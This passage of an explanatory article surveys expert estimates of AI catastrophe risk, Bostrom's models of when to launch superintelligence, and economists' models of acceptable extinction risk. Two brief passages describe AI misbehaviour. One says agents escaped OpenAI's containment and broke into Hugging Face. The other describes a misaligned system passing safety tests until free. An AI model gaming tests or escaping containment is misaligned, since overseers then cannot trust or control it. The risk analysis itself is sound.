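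Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The MIT survey counted any harm with the potential for more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas a tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people. LEAP's experts also gave a high probability when the threshold was low. Their median estimate was a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050.

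### The same question since 2012

Computer scientists were already divided over the danger of AI in 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 of them in Britain and America. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

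Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take their survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31 percent) responded. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 24 percent to "extremely good," 28 to "on balance good," 17 to "more or less neutral," 13 to "on balance bad" and 18 to "extremely bad," described in the question as an existential catastrophe.

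The 18 percent average depends heavily on who answered. More than two-thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 percent on average. The average among the 100 most-cited AI researchers was 8 percent, but only 29 of them replied. Weighting the survey's four groups equally would lower the overall average to 14 percent.

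*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023. The survey went to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 responded, a rate of 15 percent. Its question about outcomes was nearly the same as Müller and Bostrom's, but it set a higher standard for the machines, which had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

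In that survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still saw at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so about a third of all respondents held both views. Of the pessimists, 59 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of extremely good outcomes.

Across all respondents, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. The mean was 9 percent because a minority gave much higher figures, with about one in ten answering 25 percent or more. The median had also been 5 percent in 2016 and 2022, but the median chance given to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in both later surveys.

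### How one person can give both answers

Suppose a researcher divides her 100 percentage points as in the table below. The last two columns give invented values for each outcome, on a scale where never building the machines is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0.

| Outcome | Her probability | Value if the best future is superb | Value if the best future is only somewhat better |
|---|---|---|---|
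| Extremely good | 30% | 150 | 120 |
| On balance good | 30% | 110 | 110 |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| On balance bad | 12% | 60 | 60 |
| Extremely bad | 8% | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who gives 60 points to good outcomes and 20 to bad ones counts as hopeful, even if she also gives 8 points to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers are consistent, just as a surgeon can expect an operation to succeed and still warn the patient of an 8 percent chance of death.

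Her probabilities do not settle whether anyone should build the machines. With the first set of values, the expected value is

0.30 × 150 + 0.30 × 110 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.12 × 60 + 0.08 × 0 = 105.2

which is slightly better than refusing. With the second set, it is 96.2, which is slightly worse. Two researchers could therefore fill in the survey identically and disagree about whether to go ahead. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that the machines would exist, so the answers do not show how many thought building them was wise.

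### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Respondents asked how likely AI advances were to cause this gave a median of 5 percent. Those asked how likely it was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI gave a median of 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

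Forecasts of dates were even less stable. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists largely of tasks.

In 2025, the average LEAP expert predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, according to the wording quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025). This does not mean that experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, because someone certain that progress would be slower could still expect 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after an error over this distinction, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

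Another weakness is that most of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited did not respond. Of those who did, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share among everyone invited would be about 6 percent if none of the nonrespondents agreed and about 91 percent if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and offered $50 so that the survey would not attract only people worried about AI. Most groups they checked responded at similar rates, and only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

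Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 people who had ignored their survey to press them for a response, but only three answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If other skeptics did not respond for the same reason, the results would overstate how seriously the field took the danger.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The mean among researchers in the 2023 survey was 16.2 percent. The Harvard question was a slightly changed version of the survey's, asked more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

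AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting, and their dates have moved sharply. The date by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later. Respondents also expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, but it took about three. They have expected other advances too soon, and by 2023 they had given later dates for 15 of 18 milestones forecast in 2016.

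Mistakes about how fast AI will progress also affect estimates of risk. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow, 5 percent if it is rapid, and 2 percent when the institute did not specify a speed. If they underestimated the chance of rapid progress, their own answers imply that 2 percent is too low.

### Why debate did not bring the groups together

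Superforecasters have a record of accurate prediction, so their view is a useful check on the researchers'. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the survey, compares the survey with a 2022 forecasting tournament. The 88 superforecasters in the tournament gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave 3 percent, about eight times as much. There were few of these experts, so their figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

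The groups debated their forecasts but did not converge, likely in part because they started from different kinds of evidence. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who starts from that record begins with an estimated risk near zero. The starting estimate may be much higher for an AI expert who first considers what machines more capable than people could do.

New evidence would not necessarily close such a gap, even if everyone interpreted it the same way. Suppose a superforecaster initially puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4 percent and an expert puts it at 3 percent. Both learn something that is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Each should double the odds, which raises the superforecaster's estimate to about 0.8 percent and the expert's to about 5.8 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the expert's estimate is still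 more than seven times as high.

Experts also disagree about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field identified one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and thinks the danger is low, and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and thinks the danger is high. Both camps can interpret a well-behaved system as support for their view, because a tool would behave well and so might an agent that was still too weak to resist.

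Forecasters who agree about the technology can still disagree about how people will respond to it. In explaining their catastrophe forecasts for LEAP, some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

No one can score a forecast for 2100 for another 74 years, so neither group has a record on the question that divides them. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled much sooner, and AI has surprised them even on questions of that kind. In the survey that began on April 20, 2026, they forecast the length of software task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.5 hours, when the best model was at 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview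 of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### What hope implies about speed

Grace and colleagues also asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one, and 27 percent the current one. Since 68 percent of researchers were hopeful about the outcome, at least 30 percent must have been hopeful without wanting faster progress, if those who answered the question about pace were typical.

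Such a view makes sense if more time would improve the odds. The researcher in the table might support a delay that moved 4 of her 8 points from "extremely bad" to "extremely good." A pessimist could prefer speed if waiting seemed likely to make matters worse. Respondents were also told to assume that any change of pace would affect all projects equally. Someone could therefore favor slower progress worldwide but oppose a pause by one company or country that left its rivals free to continue.

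There was much more agreement on safety research, which 70 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize more than it did.

Opinion on the pace of AI development may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A few months earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace. The rise from 35 percent to more than half may overstate the change, since the new survey asked about a narrower kind of AI and included stopping as well as slowing.

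The American public leans the same way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each worded differently. Between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

In LEAP's survey, the experts' median forecast was a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the forecast's terms, because Anthropic had already released both models.

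## Nick Bostrom: calculating when to launch superintelligence

About a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey wanted slower AI progress, but they were not asked how long a delay would be worthwhile. Nick Bostrom has given two answers. In 2003, he argued that humanity should be willing to wait an extremely long time if waiting made extinction even slightly less likely. In 2026, he calculated that people alive today would often do best to wait less than ten years for superintelligence, even if it had a large chance of killing them. The answers differ mainly because in 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and in 2026 only people who already exist.

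### When a very long delay is worth it

"Astronomical Waste" (2003) is about what humanity loses by developing technology slowly. A civilization that spread through space could support an enormous number of good lives, and every year of delay is a year without them. Someone who counts all lives equally might conclude that developing technology quickly is the top priority.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more. He later summarized the paper as arguing that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. A delay loses only the first years of a great future, while extinction loses all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flourishing civilization could last until a billion years from now and that every year of it would be equally valuable. Raising the chance that it ever begins by one percentage point is then worth at least 10 million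 of those years, so a million-year delay that achieved this would be worthwhile.

This argument assumes that waiting is safe. If humanity had a 0.01 percent chance of destroying itself each year, a century of delay would cancel the whole gain. The argument supports delay only while waiting removes more risk than it adds.

Bostrom kept to this approach for years. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. For that to be true, at least 10¹⁶ future lives must be at stake, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

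### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) leaves those future lives out. It also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation. Economists, including Charles Jones, had mostly studied similar trade-offs from an impersonal view.

Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison often made by people who want to stop it. Anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease faces a small but growing risk of death each day without surgery. An operation might kill him immediately, but if it succeeds, he gains many healthy years. He could improve his odds by waiting for a better surgeon, though he might die while waiting.

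About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on building superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

As in the surgery comparison, refusing to launch is not safe for the people now alive. But a failed launch could kill everyone, whereas a failed surgery kills only the patient. On a person-affecting view, that difference matters only because of the years of life that existing people would lose.

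### How much risk a longer life could justify

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy and the median age. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

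If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The same reasoning works for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the chance stays constant, the average remaining lifespan is 1 divided by it. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better if

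x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live:

| Life expectancy after launch | Life is equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence added only ten years of life at the same quality, the limit would be 20 percent. The median expert in the LEAP survey expects about that gain from rapid AI progress, though superintelligence might do much more. Still, the 97 percent figure requires almost completely stopping aging, not just improving medicine.

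### When to stop waiting

Governments and companies can also wait for safety work to reduce the risk. A simplified version of Bostrom's model, which ignores the years people live before the launch, shows how long waiting would be worthwhile.

Let p be the risk of launching now, m the share of people who die each year, and s the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. Another year of waiting raises the chance of success by s × p. It also means that a share m of the people now alive will miss the launch. They lose something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m × (1 − p). The two are equal when

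p = m/(m + s)

Above that level of risk, it pays to wait, and below it, it pays to launch.

With m at 2.5 percent and s at 10 percent, the threshold is 2.5/12.5, or 20 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year takes about nine years to fall that far. If safety work removes only 2 percent of the risk each year, the threshold rises to 2.5/4.5, or about 56 percent. A 50 percent risk is already below that, so the rule favors launching immediately. Slower safety work leads to an earlier and much more dangerous launch because people would die faster than the risk fell.

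Bostrom's full model includes the years before launch, so its thresholds are slightly lower. It gives these waiting times:

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
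| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper lists 14.3 years where this table lists 31.4, but a reader in the paper's online discussion noticed that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.

The calculated wait before launch is short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon falls. It is often short when safety work is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. The waits are longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high. Someone who shared the median AI researcher's estimate of a 5 percent risk, and cared only about existing people, would launch immediately unless safety work was very fast. Even with a starting risk of 95 percent, most of the waits are under 20 years.

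The model makes short delays look worse than they are because it assumes a constant death rate, when in fact most people die when they are old. A rate of 2.5 percent gives people an average of 40 more years, but it also implies about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. With m at 0.8 percent and s at 10 percent, the simplified rule gives a threshold of about 7 percent, and a 50 percent risk would justify waiting about 19 years instead of nine. The best answer is probably between the two, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. A serious chance of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the delay would also raise m.

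### Impatience, better lives and caution

The paper's most famous number, a highest acceptable risk of 97 percent in the choice between launching now and never launching, depends on people valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. They may care less about distant years. If they discount the future at 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 1,400 years after a successful launch are then worth about 33 years, and the 40 years without it about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44 percent.

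Better lives after the launch favor launching sooner. If each year were twice as good, the limit would rise from 44 percent to 72 percent. But even an infinitely good life would not always justify an immediate launch, because people would still want the best chance of reaching it. Discounting can then work in the opposite direction, because an impatient person who expects life after the launch to be far better will want it to start sooner.

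The case for waiting is stronger if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, which suggests that they do. Bostrom bases this part of the model on studies of how people value longer lives. By his middle estimate, without discounting, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

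For a starting risk of 50 percent, adding these considerations one at a time gives the following waits:

| Considerations included | 1% of risk removed yearly | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Adding caution | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

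The assumptions about value hardly matter when safety work is fast, but when it is slow, the best wait ranges from nothing to 29 years, depending on preferences that vary from person to person. Nobody has measured how fast safety work is reducing the risk, so nobody knows which column of the table applies.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom doubts that safety work will proceed at a steady pace. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can examine it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

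In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months after AGI arrives. The rate falls to 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. Safety work therefore cuts the risk almost in half in the first 1.3 years, then cuts what remains by less than a quarter over the next five. The best pause lasts less than four months if the system starts with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, 1.3 years if the chance is 20 or 50 percent, and a little over six years if it is 80 percent.

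If safety work goes fastest once AGI exists, it can also make sense to build AGI sooner. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Developers would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

Following the first half of the slogan can mean accepting a much higher risk. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, that safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then, and that the risk today is 50 percent. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause in Bostrom's model is 1.3 years after AGI arrives, by which time the risk has fallen to about 16 percent. If people could have AGI immediately, the best choice in the model is to take it, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. This would add 10 points to the chance of killing everyone in order to launch ten years earlier. Bostrom thinks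 the arrival date is hard to change and that a small change in the final pause probably matters more.

Bostrom's figures for the burst of progress are assumptions. They are plausible, since most of what researchers know about training AI to behave well comes from experiments on real models, but researchers also have to keep the system contained while they study it. OpenAI failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though those agents were much less capable than a superintelligence.

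### Letting tests set the date

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when AGI arrives. The risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk.

A single test of this kind can separate terrible systems from reasonable ones but not good ones from mediocre ones. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 10 or 80 percent. The safer kind has a 90 percent chance of passing and the more dangerous kind has a 20 percent chance, so a pass raises the chance that the system is the safer kind from 50 to about 82 percent. If the two possible risks were 10 and 20 percent, a pass would raise that chance only to about 53 percent.

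When tests are available, the best plan is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because people stop waiting after good results. By the model's measure, existing people benefit in both cases.

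Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if decision-makers will act on the results. The tests also have to show how a system would behave outside them. A misaligned system that recognized a test could behave well until it was free, and repeated passes would then make a dangerous system look safer than it was. Häggström points to growing evidence that present systems are beginning to understand their own situation.

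### Who gains from hurrying

The best launch date for the average person is too late for some people and too early for others. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, then under the simplified rule someone with about ten years left to live should accept a launch at a risk of 50 percent. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to about 14 percent. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

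Many philosophers think benefits to the worst-off should count for more. According to Bostrom, this favors an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people are among the worst-off. People in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is shorter.

The opposite conclusion follows if about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. An early launch would then be most risky for the young, and the old would gain little from it. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

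This case for hurrying assumes that the treatments would reach everyone. A participant in the online discussion asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received them. The world's average remaining lifespan would rise by about four and a half hours, and nearly everyone would have faced the risk of extinction without benefiting. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore supports speed only if somebody first makes sure they will share in the benefits.

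### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because no one can simply choose a launch date. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A ban with an exception for national security could move the work into military projects with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving while training stopped, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

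A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always means to get into the cold water but never does. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and take extra precautions while it is ahead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, while many of the pauses in his model last more than a year. An international agreement could provide the extra time, though he fears that a strict one would stop development everywhere and might require oppressive enforcement. He is more hopeful about a short halt to large training runs in the United States and China, with inspections.

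One reader objected that much of Bostrom's list describes failed pauses, and that a successful one would last until there was broad agreement that going ahead was safe. Several items do describe failures, but governments can't guarantee that a pause they attempt will succeed. Bostrom's own plan could also fail, because it would require companies and countries that had spent years racing to AGI to stop just when it became most valuable. He gives no comparable list of ways this could go wrong.

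### What the 97 percent figure means

A footnote in the paper says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader in the online discussion pointed out that, under Bostrom's first calculation, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore be exactly as good as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second is worse, because the first leaves survivors who can have children.

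Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to read the calculation as showing that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that a launch would raise average life expectancy if the risk were below that. The later models include caution, discounting and the option of waiting, and in most of them the launch comes at a much lower risk.

He added that choosing people to kill may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These points explain why killing 97 percent of people for certain seems so repellent, but they do not make a 97 percent chance of extinction attractive. Launching a system that will probably kill everyone also goes beyond allowing technology to progress.

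According to the footnote, the probability covers only deaths. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97 percent. Another reader pointed out that survival could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people aligned AI with themselves and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models do not include such outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

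### Who should decide

Häggström had long admired Bostrom and was shocked by the paper. He accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself free to tell critics that he was only exploring one ethical view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later. He fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar complaint in the online discussion. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper this way and said he had never been good at staying on message. The title, introduction and conclusion all state that the paper is about existing people. But the sentence in the conclusion that calls surgery the appropriate comparison omits this limit, so it could look like a general verdict if quoted alone.

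Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient normally chooses whether to have an operation, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a permanent ban. Bostrom told Kulveit that people can study the trade-offs without settling who should make the decision, just as a patient can use advice about surgery. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone the right to act on the result. In recent polls, most Americans thought AI was already moving too fast.

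### A little concern for future people

Kulveit mainly objected that ordinary people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting, but concern for aging parents favors hurrying. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis. He would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but he thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views.

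Oliver Habryka, another participant, called indifference to everyone who might come later "deeply sociopathic." He pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to all possible future people. For example, they spend far more on amenities for the present population than on preventing climate change. Habryka replied that people can care less about future generations and still care a great deal whether there are any. He expected almost any politician to consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they went on to live happily.

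Habryka's reply matters because even modest concern for future people greatly changes the results. A reader reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model, starting with a 20 percent risk of extinction that safety work reduces by a tenth each year. People who cared only about themselves would wait eight months to launch and live another 1,120 years on average. If they were willing to give up 10 percent of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still average about 1,008. By the same formula, the longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

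## Charles Jones and other economists: how much extinction risk growth could justify

Bostrom measured the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, began with higher consumption, the benefit economists more often study. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), he calculates how large a chance of extinction people should accept to become much richer. The acceptable risk ranges from about 2 percent to almost 100 percent, depending largely on how much rich people gain from becoming richer still.

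### When to switch the machine off

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who wants the best for the whole population decides how many years to run the AI. Jones simplifies the algebra by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

The planner has to put a value on a year of life. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

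Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Running AI for one more year raises consumption in every future year by a fraction g. It also brings a chance δ of losing all those future years, each worth v. The planner should therefore continue as long as δ × v is less than g, and stop when

v = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they affect the gain and the loss equally.

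With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. Since v starts at 6, the planner should switch AI on. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they would pay more for another year of life, so v rises. The planner stops using AI when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called curvature. With a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. With a curvature of 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

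If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, logarithmic utility gives v = 6 + ln c, so v reaches 10 when ln c is 4 and people are about 55 times as rich as today. At 10 percent growth, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

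| Curvature | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches AI on, whatever the curvature. Jones says he "completely made up" both rates, and nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell whether it is 1 percent or 2.

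### What more money is worth to the rich

In Jones's model, a year of life at the average American's current living standard is worth 6, on a scale where death is 0. With logarithmic utility, becoming 55 times as rich raises that value to 10, and further growth can raise it without limit. With a curvature of 2, the value is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Even infinite wealth could then not raise it above 7, only a sixth more than today's value.

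Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when AI arrives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
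| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1 percent is easy to reconstruct. If consumption would otherwise stand still, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain, which halves the limit at Jones's discount rate.

In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. That is almost exactly the highest risk worth accepting for 10 percent growth at a curvature of 2, so a slightly different view of what money is worth would reverse the decision to accept it or not.

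Most estimates put curvature above 1, which favors caution. But they come largely from how people save and take risks at ordinary incomes, so they are a weak guide to what someone would gain from becoming 55 times as rich. Jones rejects logarithmic utility because it implies that infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner get much lower limits. With AI-driven growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction at a curvature of 1, but only 0.28 percent at 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table and formula give 0.28.)

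Much of the difference from Jones comes from an assumption about poverty. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed for life to be worth living. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that minimum is one dollar a year. On that assumption, life today is so close to the best possible that more money can add almost nothing. In Jones's model, at a curvature of 2, the minimum is a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, though many people who live on less would say their lives are worth living. If Growiec and Prettner used Jones's minimum, their limit at a curvature of 2 would rise from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent.

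### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's table, doubling the length of life raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 to 29 percent at a curvature of 2. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra wealth does, and years of life are also what extinction takes away. Bostrom's much higher limit also comes from longer lives, in his case 1,400 years.

Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The planner also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so the combined discount rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Dividing 1 by each rate gives the total weight of the future, which rises from 50 to about 67. That increase would justify an extinction risk of 25 percent even if nobody became richer.

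Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the extinction risk a planner accepts, depending on what AI brings. If it brings only infinite consumption, a planner who discounts the future much less accepts a risk of 3.1 percent instead of 7.1 percent, because more is at stake. If AI also doubles the length of life, the acceptable risk rises from about 30 percent to 91 percent, because the planner counts the extra years that all later generations would live.

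Jones compares using AI now with never having the longer lives at all, so his result only seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument that people who care about the far future should wait. If ordinary medicine could double lifespans a century later, the generations born before then would lose many years of life by refusing AI, but later generations would lose nothing. Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall may be the best choice, although his model does not include that option.

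### Growing out of danger

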